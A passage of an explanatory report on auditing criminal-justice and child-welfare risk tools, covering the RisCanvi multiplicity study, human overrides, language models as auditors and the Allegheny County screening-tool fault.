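This is much more agreement than earlier studies found in the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have ruled out models that would have disagreed more. The two methods also measure different things, since Cooper and colleagues changed the training sample each time, while the 78 models were all trained on data from the same people. The search found only part of the Rashomon set, so an equally accurate model that it missed might give a different prediction for a person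 on whom all 78 agree.

### When all the models are wrong together

Agreement was high because the models made largely the same errors. Singh and Castillo report that a rule predicting reoffending only when all 78 models did caught 68.9% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 27.8% of the others. In a group of 1,881 people with about 550 reoffenders, these rates mean that all 78 models predicted reoffending for about 750 people, about 370 of whom did not reoffend.

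A unanimous prediction of reoffending was therefore right only about half the time. That is well above the overall rate of 29%, so the prediction carried some information, but anyone who treated the agreement of 78 models as confirmation would have been badly misled. Abstaining when the models disagreed would not have helped these 370 people, because the models agreed about them.

The models' shared errors have several likely causes. All the models used the same 43 facts and learned from the same training data, in which reoffenders were overrepresented. The researchers chose models by balanced error, which gives the error rate among reoffenders the same weight as the error rate among everyone else. When reoffenders are a minority, this standard favours flagging people whose risk is above average, even if it is below 50%. In many of the 370 cases, the models probably predicted the wrong outcome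 for this reason, without misestimating the risk. The teams' errors in the Fragile Families Challenge overlapped in much the same way.

Disagreement among equally good models is more useful to a reviewer than agreement because it shows whose result depends on an arbitrary choice of model. An agency can find these people on the day of the assessment, without waiting for outcomes.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

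Singh and Castillo propose that when the models disagree, the prisoner should get the lowest of their risk scores. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means flagging the prisoner only if all 78 models do.

The policy is based on the criminal-law principle that doubt should favour the accused. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future conduct, which already implies that the assessment is uncertain. A prisoner who cannot see the formula also cannot show that an equally good model would have given a lower score. The policy gives the prisoner the lower score that a successful appeal on that ground would have secured.

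The table shows results for the people released in 2019. The numbers of people are approximate, calculated from the published rates. The second row averages ten points systems built without the search for equal error rates. CatBoost is a more complex machine-learning method that Dribia had recommended as a replacement.

| Method | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | Predictions correct |
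|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 84.3% (465) | 5.2% (70) | 71.5% |
| Single points system | 17.0% (95) | 43.0% (570) | 64.6% |
| CatBoost | 12.1% (65) | 46.6% (620) | 63.6% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 31.1% (170) | 27.8% (370) | 71.2% |

Singh and Castillo do not state how they turned RisCanvi's three levels into a yes or no. The 84% is close to Dribia's 81%, so they probably, like Dribia, counted only "high" as a prediction of reoffending. If so, some of the reoffenders RisCanvi missed were rated medium risk and may have received closer attention from staff.

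Compared with a single points system, the lowest-risk policy wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people but missed about 75 more reoffenders, which is worse for public safety. The policy also had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for reoffenders and for everyone else) than averaging the models, choosing one at random or taking the highest score. The rate of wrongly flagged people differed by only half a percentage point between the groups the researchers compared.

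The policy is much stricter than RisCanvi, however. It would flag about 300 more people who reoffend and about 300 more who do not. A prisoner who was not going to reoffend would be about five times as likely to be flagged as under RisCanvi. The two methods make almost the same number of correct predictions, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would be about as accurate. Which method is better depends on how an agency weighs missed reoffenders against people wrongly flagged.

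The policy may also work partly because of the training data. Models trained on data with too many reoffenders tend to predict reoffending too often, and taking the lowest score corrects for that. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this effect but argue that any agency would face it, because outcomes for recently released people are always incomplete. They did not compare the policy with simply raising one model's threshold, which would also reduce the number of people wrongly flagged. Adding a model to the group can lower a person's score but never raise it, so an agency would have to fix the group in advance. Otherwise, it could make the policy more lenient just by continuing to search for models.

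The lowest score can also come from different models at different times. A prisoner might complete a treatment programme and see no change at the next assessment because the model that now produces the lowest score gives little weight to treatment.

### What staff do with the score

RisCanvi's score does not determine any decision, and staff may change the risk level if they give reasons. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use such a score. Andrés Pueyo, who led RisCanvi's development, was one of the researchers. Participants saw the factors recorded about a released prisoner and predicted whether the person would return to prison for a new crime within two years. Some then saw the estimate from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their answer.

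The participants included online workers, students and practitioners of data science, and people with a background in criminology, social work or prisons, some of whom used RisCanvi in their jobs. Seeing the estimate made every group slightly more accurate, and people tended to move their answers towards it. The students and professionals did better than the online workers, and this was the only statistically significant gain. In discussion groups, professionals said they would not want a fully automated system, but they valued the tool for training, consistency and checking difficult cases.

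The experiment gives some support for keeping trained people involved, but it does not show how well they correct the tool's errors in practice. The participants saw only the recorded factors, while prison staff can interview the prisoner and may have known them for years. Carlos Castillo, who worked on both this experiment and the study of the 78 models, told El País (2021) that people given the 43 factors predict about as well as the tool, which fits the argument that a reviewer with the same facts has little to add. Singh and Castillo also cite the experiment as evidence that both lay people and experts tend to overestimate risk, so a reviewer may be more likely to add false positives than to remove them.

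Little public information exists about how often staff change the risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff evaluations seem to match the tool's in the great majority of cases, but gives no rate. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who heads Eticas, told Desmarais that nobody was measuring how people handle the tool's suggestions. Without a record of each change and its later outcome, the prison service cannot know whether its staff improve on the score. Researchers in the United States have been able to study judges' overrides because courts there keep such records.

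Lowering a prisoner's risk score may not protect them, even when the change is well-founded. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 investigation in the newspaper Público, which reported several cases in which staff lowered a high score and justified the change, but prosecutors then cited the original score in parole proceedings to oppose release.

Other research suggests why prosecutors might do this. According to El Món's *Estos son los motivos del bloqueo sistemático de la fiscalía*, Albert González-Jiménez of Pompeu Fabra University analysed 2,764 court rulings from 2019 to 2024 on prosecutors' appeals against moving prisoners to open conditions. He found that prosecutors saw a contradiction between a medium or high risk profile and open conditions, and that risk assessment tools gave them more grounds to appeal. When the conviction is for a serious crime, the appeal suspends the move until a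 court rules. A high score could therefore delay a prisoner's move even after staff have corrected it, unless the court treats the corrected level as valid.

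## Language models as auditors

An agency could use a large language model to check a risk prediction in three ways. The model could compare the answers on the form with the case file to look for input errors. It could compare the tool's code with the specification to look for implementation errors. Or it could predict the person's behaviour itself and flag the cases where it disagrees with the tool. A reviewer can check a reported conflict with a file or specification the same day, but can't check the model's prediction, or the tool's, until the outcome is known.

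### Comparing the form with the case file

The closest evidence on language models as auditors comes from studies in which they extract facts from legal and social-work documents. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a model identified 97 to 98% of the child-custody appeal rulings that gave custody to the father, while human annotators identified 91%. The annotators often struggled to keep track of the people involved and to distinguish the outcome from earlier decisions.

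Case notes seem harder. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a model searched child-welfare notes for passages about specific activities in a family's plan. When the activity was writing a safety plan for a child's return home, the model also picked out passages about safety in general. Its false positives rose slightly as cases became longer.

Running a language model again is a weak check on its answers. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) found that a model's answers could be consistent across repeated runs and still differ from those of human annotators. The model was more accurate on drunk-driving cases after experts refined the definitions. A model that checks a risk form would also need the definitions the tool's developers used, such as whether unpaid care counts as work.

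None of these three studies compared a risk tool's entries with the file behind them, and direct tests of this seem scarce. An agency should measure how many entries are wrong, what share of those the model catches, and what share of correct entries it flags by mistake. In an invented example, 1,000 forms have 26 entries each, and 1% of the entries (260) are wrong. A model that catches 90% of the wrong entries and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones would produce 234 justified flags and about 515 false alarms. Fewer than a third of the flags would be justified, but a clerk would have about 750 entries to look up instead of 26,000. If the model has to quote the passage behind each flag, ordinary software can confirm that the passage exists. The model will still miss any error that appears in both the form and the file.

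### Reading the code and the specification

A language model can reduce the work of a recomputation audit by writing a second version of the tool from the published formula. Ordinary software then runs both versions on the same inputs and lists the differences. The model's mistakes usually appear as differences too, and a person can trace them. A mistake stays hidden only if both versions contain it, so it is safer not to show the model the original code while it writes. This method would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas, but it would not help with COMPAS unless Northpointe released its formula.

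*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in criminal justice, though not for checking risk scores. The platform Redo.io uses 95,000 California prison records to look for racial disparities in sentencing. Conventional code calculates the statistics, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, only explains them. In 30 test reports, human evaluators gave the model 0.80 out of 1 for explaining the uncertainty of the results but 0.61 for the limits of the sample size.

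A specification can also be wrong. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models avoid one such fault when they write prediction code. In one scenario, child-protection hotline staff decide whether to investigate a call. They need to know the risk to the child without an investigation, but the past outcomes include those of children whose families were investigated and perhaps received services.

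Suppose staff investigated 50 of 100 similar calls. Of the 50 children whose calls they did not investigate, 20 (40%) were the subject of a new report within six months, compared with 10 (20%) of the others. A model trained on all 100 calls estimates the risk at 30%, which is too low for deciding whether to investigate. A model trained only on the calls that staff did not investigate estimates it at 40%, which is right if the recorded facts capture everything that influenced which calls staff chose.

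Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for prediction code and varied how much guidance the request contained. Without guidance, the six models they tested in August 2026 handled the child-welfare problem correctly in none of 169 attempts. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 34 of 150 attempts (23%), and Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of those successes. When the request described in plain language how an investigation affects later outcomes, the older models succeeded in 51% of attempts and the newer ones in nearly all.

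In 86 of the newer models' 150 unguided attempts, the written explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it. In 63 of these 86, the response at least included a warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. A reviewer therefore has to check the code as well as the explanation.

This experiment used synthetic child-welfare records and tested writing code, which is a different skill from auditing it. Still, the experiment suggests that an agency should tell a language model which decision the score supports before asking it whether the specification makes sense.

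### Finding planted errors

Researchers have tested error detection more directly by planting mistakes in scientific papers and asking language models to review them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, into 55 conference submissions. Two older models with freely downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check the text raised this to 22.2%. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

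More capable models do much better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of planted errors when it reviewed each paper in a single pass, and 71.6% when a program fed it one passage at a time with a running summary of the paper. In *FLAWS* (2025), published about seven months earlier, the best model identified 39.1%, even with ten guesses per paper. The two tests used different papers and errors, so the increase is only a rough sign of progress.

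GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of flaws in experimental design but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers. OxRec's wrong drug coefficient was an error of the second type, and no reader could have spotted it without the published value. Conventional software can find every difference between two lists of coefficients, so an agency has little reason to give that task to a language model.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how many of the models' comments in this test were mistaken. They examined 283 comments that users of a public version had marked as unhelpful, and the most common fault, found in 109 of them, was describing a problem that did not exist. In a court or probation service, each false alarm would take up staff time, and staff who see too many may start to ignore the flags.

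### A second opinion on the prediction

Checking the prediction itself is the hardest task for a language model, because the same-information argument applies if the model sees only the tool's inputs. The model might still have learned something about reoffending from its training that a formula fitted to local data does not capture.

Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested language models on records of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003. The outcome was a new arrest within four years. When the researchers asked a language model directly who would reoffend, it predicted that nobody would. They then used a statistical model to sort the defendants into ten groups of people with similar risk, gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini pairs from the same group, and asked which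 person was more likely to reoffend. Each person's score was the number of times the model chose them.

The score added nothing significant to the recorded facts. The model, GPT-4o-mini, relied mostly on past arrests and convictions, which often predict reoffending but did not in this group. The same method slightly improved predictions of school pupils' algebra results, so it can draw on general knowledge when that knowledge is useful. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and a current model might have done better, but even the recorded facts predicted little about these defendants.

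A language model is more likely to help when it can read information the formula ignores. In *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied low-security treatment facilities where residents sent each other short written messages of praise or correction. Facts recorded before entry predicted a return to prison within three years with an AUC slightly above 0.5. Adding more than 200,000 messages raised the AUC to 0.70–0.72, about the level of COMPAS.

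The researchers used BERT, an early language model far weaker than current ones, to turn the messages into numbers, so the improvement came from the new information in the messages. The improvement was large partly because the recorded facts were almost useless on their own. Few agencies have an archive of such messages, and residents might write differently if they knew their messages affected a risk score.

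### When several models agree

Consulting several language models helps only if they make different mistakes. Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

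similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68, and their similarity is 0. If they agree on 84 questions instead, the similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

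| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated mistakes | Similarity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| First model's 20 errors on which the second disagrees | 16 | 8 |

An auditor who reviews the cases where the two models disagree would find 80% of the first model's errors if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but only 40% if their similarity is 0.5. In both cases, the first model is wrong in half of the disagreements. Agreement is also less reliable at the higher similarity, as the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from about 6% to 14%.

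When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. Goel and colleagues count this as disagreement, and they also account for the probability each model gives each answer. They compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. In a separate test, nine models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

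*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 349 models that had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the overlap.

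In the same study, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, a task closer to risk assessment because it involves judging people. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, were again strongly correlated. On all three tasks, more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a question. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the three models provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding eight other models, five of them much weaker, raised this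 to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model beat a panel of nine.

A high correlation between models' errors is harder to interpret when the predictions are about the future. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that correctly give everyone a 35% risk will therefore have identical errors, a correlation of 1, without sharing any bias. Part of Spiro's figure must reflect events that were hard to predict. Some of the error was avoidable, though, since the human forecasters on the same website were considerably more accurate.

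Using several models can still help find errors in documents. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than the best one alone. Together they catch more because only one model needs to flag an error, and a person can then check the flag against the text. However, their false alarms also add up. When a panel of models predicts reoffending, a reviewer has nothing comparable to check the prediction against, so the models' agreement can easily look like stronger evidence than it is, as it did with the 78 models in Catalonia.

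### What better models could fix

Optimism about language models as auditors is most justified for checking files and code. Models that misread long case notes or overlook a changed number are failing at tasks that have correct answers, and in Zhang and Coston's experiment, models released weeks or months apart differed greatly. Cheaper checking could also let an agency test its software after every update and compare every form with the file, where it now checks occasional samples or nothing.

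A more capable model could also correct a badly fitted formula by recognising a pattern that the formula's developers missed. But the model cannot tell from a criminal record that the court register contains a false conviction, or that a defendant will lose his job next month.

Interview notes, letters and messages may reveal differences between people whose records look the same, and reading them is the most promising way for a language model to improve on a formula. They also contain their writers' opinions, so a model could turn an officer's dislike of a client into a higher risk estimate. A language model that uses such text to challenge a score is a new risk assessment tool, so an agency would have to test its calibration and error rates on past cases. Selective labels would also limit these tests, because past decisions affect which outcomes were observed.

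## Allegheny County: child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

Screeners, the hotline workers who take reports of child abuse and neglect, hear information that a risk formula never receives, such as the caller's account of what happened. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help screeners decide which reports to investigate. A software fault gave researchers a chance to see whether screeners use what they hear to correct a wrong score.

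### From a call to an investigation

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. Screeners decide whether to investigate reports of other risks, such as neglect or a parent's drug use. These reports made up about 82% of the total after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

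*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that a screener takes 25 to 35 minutes on average to handle a call. The screener can search the county's records for everyone involved, and the software then displays a score from 1 to 20. In the tool's first version, one model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another estimated the chance of a new report. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

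Suppose a report concerns two children. The removal model gives them 14 and 16, and the other model gives them 12 and 19. The screener sees the highest of the four scores, 19. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software adds a "mandatory" flag, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. This report has no flag, because its highest removal score is 16.

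The caseworker who investigates the family never sees the score, according to a research review by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

### Zeros in place of family histories

For two and a half years, the software often failed to retrieve the data it needed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) traces the fault mainly to live database queries that wrongly returned zeros. For example, the software could score a child with three earlier reports as if there had been none.

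The formula and the county's records were both right, but an implementation error in the software connecting them gave the formula false inputs. An audit like the one of OxRec, which ran every combination of answers through the code, would probably have missed this error. To find it, an auditor would have had to compare the data the software used on the day with the data in the database.

Once the fault was known, researchers could compare the score that the screener saw for each report with the score that the tool should have displayed. The second score is "correct" only in that it follows from the formula and the right facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out reports without a score and those that gave screeners no choice.

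A re-analysis with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) uses a slightly different sample of 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and right in only 22%. Most errors were small, and about 10% exceeded five points. The errors in the flags were more serious. Of the 2,849 reports that should have been flagged, 1,958 (69%) were not, while only 41 reports were flagged by mistake.

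### Which score the decisions followed

Screeners' decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one. They chose to investigate around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest correct scores.

The difference is clearest among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if screeners had relied on the displayed score alone. Caseworkers later opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the extra investigations were justified.

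When reports should have had a flag, screeners also investigated them at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. But with about 41 mistaken flags, the nine-point difference could easily be chance. In their re-analysis, reports with mistaken flags seemed more likely than similar reports to lead to an investigation and less likely to need services. This may reflect automation bias, but there are again too few cases to be sure.

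Cheng and Chouldechova compared 14,475 reports with similar allegations and the same displayed score. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was right, but only 4 points less likely when it was too high. They may find an understated risk easier to recognise or prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child in danger.

### Correcting the score or ignoring it

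A screener could have done all this without recognising that a score was wrong. Someone who ignored the displayed score and read the family's history would also make decisions in line with the correct score, because that score largely summarises the history.

Screeners paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports that should have had a flag, up from 58% of comparable reports before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. Most of those reports had no flag on the screen, so the flags cannot explain the whole increase. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and suggest that introducing the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family histories in general.

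The fault did not affect families at random, because a zero is wrong only for a family that has something on record. Reports with understated scores were more likely to lead to services than other reports with the same correct score, which suggests that they were riskier in ways the tool did not measure. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so researchers cannot calculate which wrong scores it would have produced for reports made before the tool was introduced.

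The two scores also differed in some cases because the records of who was involved, such as the suspected perpetrator, had changed after the call. An investigation might prompt such a change, and the recalculated score would then depend partly on the screener's decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes probably affected scores less than the zeros did.

The study's most serious limit is that it has no record of whether children came to harm after screeners closed their reports, so it cannot show how many dangerous cases screeners missed. For investigated families, it measures success by whether another worker decided to offer services. That decision is a useful check because the worker had not seen the score, but the worker may have relied on much of the same family history as the screener.

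### Why independent information matters

The screeners had two sources that the fault had not affected, the caller's account and the county's database, where they could read the earlier reports that the software had turned into zeros. A reviewer who saw only the score, or a summary produced by the same faulty queries, could not have noticed what was missing.

Case review is generally useful only if the reviewer has information that the error has not affected and enough time to consult it. Even then, reviewers can still miss the error. Dutch probation officers interviewed their clients but did not notice that OxRec's scores were wrong.

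De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that experience might matter too, because many screeners had decided such cases before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool was introduced, with 16 who started later and 49 temporary staff. For reports without a flag, an understated score raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points among senior and temporary staff and 15 among newer staff. Screeners therefore do not seem to need experience from before the tool to make this kind of correction, although newer staff may have learned from senior colleagues. Newer staff followed the displayed score slightly more closely.

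De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a screener shown a list of the facts behind each score might have spotted a false zero, but might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

Screeners made good decisions in individual cases, but this did not lead to a repair. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the screeners were unaware of the fault, which lasted until February 2019, two months after the county introduced a second version of the tool (Allegheny County, 2019). The county's research review describes later interviews in which screeners said they did not know which facts the tool used and that managers discounted their feedback. Some re-ran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved. If the same was true in the tool's first years, a screener who thought a score looked odd had little reason to suspect the software or to hope that a complaint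 would change it.

The screeners' success also concerned past facts they could look up, so it does not show that they predict a child's future better than a correctly calculated score. Letting workers disregard a score protects families when the tool is faulty, but it also limits how much an accurate tool can help. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) studied recorded discussions among child-welfare caseworkers and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the tool relied too much on history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision.

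### Screeners' discretion and racial gaps

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every child it rated high risk. The county replied that the researchers' data misidentified some children and that they should exclude active cases differently, and it sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

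| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
| Original data: screeners with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| New data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| New data: screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| New data: screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main finding held, but the accuracy comparison reversed. Judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, the tool alone had been right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the new data, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

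The table may exaggerate how much the screeners narrowed the gap. On the new data, the tool alone would have selected about 59% of the Black and white children for investigation, while the screeners selected about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the tool select the same number of reports as the screeners. The tool would then have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. The screeners' gap was 9 points (62% and 53%), the same as before the tool was introduced.

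Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners widened the gap by trusting the tool more for one group than for another, as some judges have done with bail recommendations. The gap in screeners' decisions was smaller because they considered factors besides the score.

The software fault explains another apparent racial disparity. At the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about Black children than one about white children. Cheng and Chouldechova found that this difference almost disappeared once they accounted for the direction of the score errors, because scores for white children were more often too high. An auditor who saw only the displayed scores might have blamed the screeners for a difference the software had created.

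In its research review, the county defends the tool with a different comparison, between screeners who have the tool and screeners who don't. It cites a 2023 study in which Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Two of the study's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, though the county describes the study as independent in its evaluation summary. The Stanford researchers the county commissioned estimated that the gap in all discretionary investigations narrowed by 32%, which was not statistically significant.

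These findings can all be true. A tool can help screeners treat similar families more alike even if following its scores automatically would produce a wider gap than the screeners' own decisions do. Fogliato and colleagues may have seen no change in the gap because they studied the first 17 months, when many scores were wrong. The review's figures for the later study extend to 2020, after the repair.

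A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, supports Allegheny County's view. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, who ran the trial, report in *Better Together?* (2025) that access to the risk score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Allegheny County's review cites a 2022 version of their study, in which the tool halved the racial gap in investigations and reduced the gap in hospital treatment for child injuries by 56%. The hospital figure comes closer to measuring harm than anything in the Allegheny studies of screeners' decisions.

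### Criticism and current use

A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article for the campaign group Project Milk Carton, reports that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings.

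The county's review describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others objected that such tools extend surveillance of families and repeat existing bias. The review says that many of these concerns seem unjustified and that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. It also says that before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. This comparison assumes that the tool's scores are right, because the risk categories come from the tool itself.

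Critics and the county also disagree about what the score measures. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The research review describes it more exactly as the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within that time. A judge can remove only children whose cases reach the court, so the prediction partly reflects which families the authorities watch.

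The county was still using the tool in October 2026. Screeners no longer see a number for every report. If the score is 18 or more and a child in the household is under 16, they see a "high-risk" label, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, they see a "low-risk" label, and the software preselects closing the report. Supervisors can override either choice and regularly do.

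These defaults would make a fault like the first one more dangerous. Suppose a report concerns children aged 8 and 10, and false zeros lower its score from 15 to 11. In 2017 the screener would have seen an 11 and could have opened an investigation without special approval. Under the rules in the county's 2024 review, the software would preselect closing the report, and a supervisor would have to reverse that choice.

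## Judges and pretrial risk scores in the United States

When Allegheny County's screeners made up for a faulty score, they relied on past events they could look up. A bail judge who overrides a correctly calculated score is usually predicting that the defendant will behave better or worse than the score suggests. Such overrides reduce errors only if judges can tell which defendants the tool is wrong about. Researchers have been able to test whether judges can do this because American courts keep records of the scores, the judges' decisions and what released defendants did next.

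### Lay people against COMPAS

In one study, people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave each of 400 online workers short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants. The average worker was right 62% of the time. Pooling the answers about each defendant raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dressel said in Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) that the findings called into question the entire use of such tools in courtrooms. Tan and colleagues later used the workers' answers in their attempt to combine COMPAS with human judgment.

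Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. The workers got feedback after every answer and saw little except the facts that best predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to read long and partly irrelevant files.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 online participants, who each assessed 50 people and gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Some participants, chosen at random, received feedback. Besides the original data, they used COMPAS data on violent reoffending and records from two states that use another tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). For the LSI-R cases, some participants saw five basic facts about each person and others saw ten more, on subjects such as work, education and drinking.

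| Broward County data | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who reoffended | 48% | 11% |
| Correct predictions: participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Correct predictions: participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Correct predictions: COMPAS | 65% | 89% |

The first column confirms the earlier result. In the second, participants without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they overestimated the risk, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violent reoffending was. COMPAS's 89% accuracy was no better than predicting that nobody would reoffend violently.

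Comparing how well people and tools rank defendants avoids this problem. In one of the LSI-R states, only 9% of people returned to prison. Participants who saw all 15 facts put 58% of these reoffenders in the riskier half of their ranking, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R put 74% in its riskier half, and a statistical model built by the researchers put 80%. With only five facts, participants ranked people about as well as a model limited to the same five. The ten extra facts improved the model's ranking but hardly helped the participants.

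Scientific American reported that researchers from the first experiment contested these results. The two studies nevertheless agree closely on the data they share, and differ on how far that result extends to a courtroom. Lin and colleagues have the better case there, because few judges get instant feedback or deal with groups in which half the people reoffend. But neither experiment gave participants information that a tool could not have used, and such information is the main reason for letting a judge override a score.

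### Knowing when to disagree

People also have to recognise when their own judgment is better than a tool's in order to correct it. In the 2019 experiment *Disparate Interactions*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict how defendants would behave before trial, and showed some of them a risk tool's estimate. Participants who saw the estimate predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the tool, according to the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

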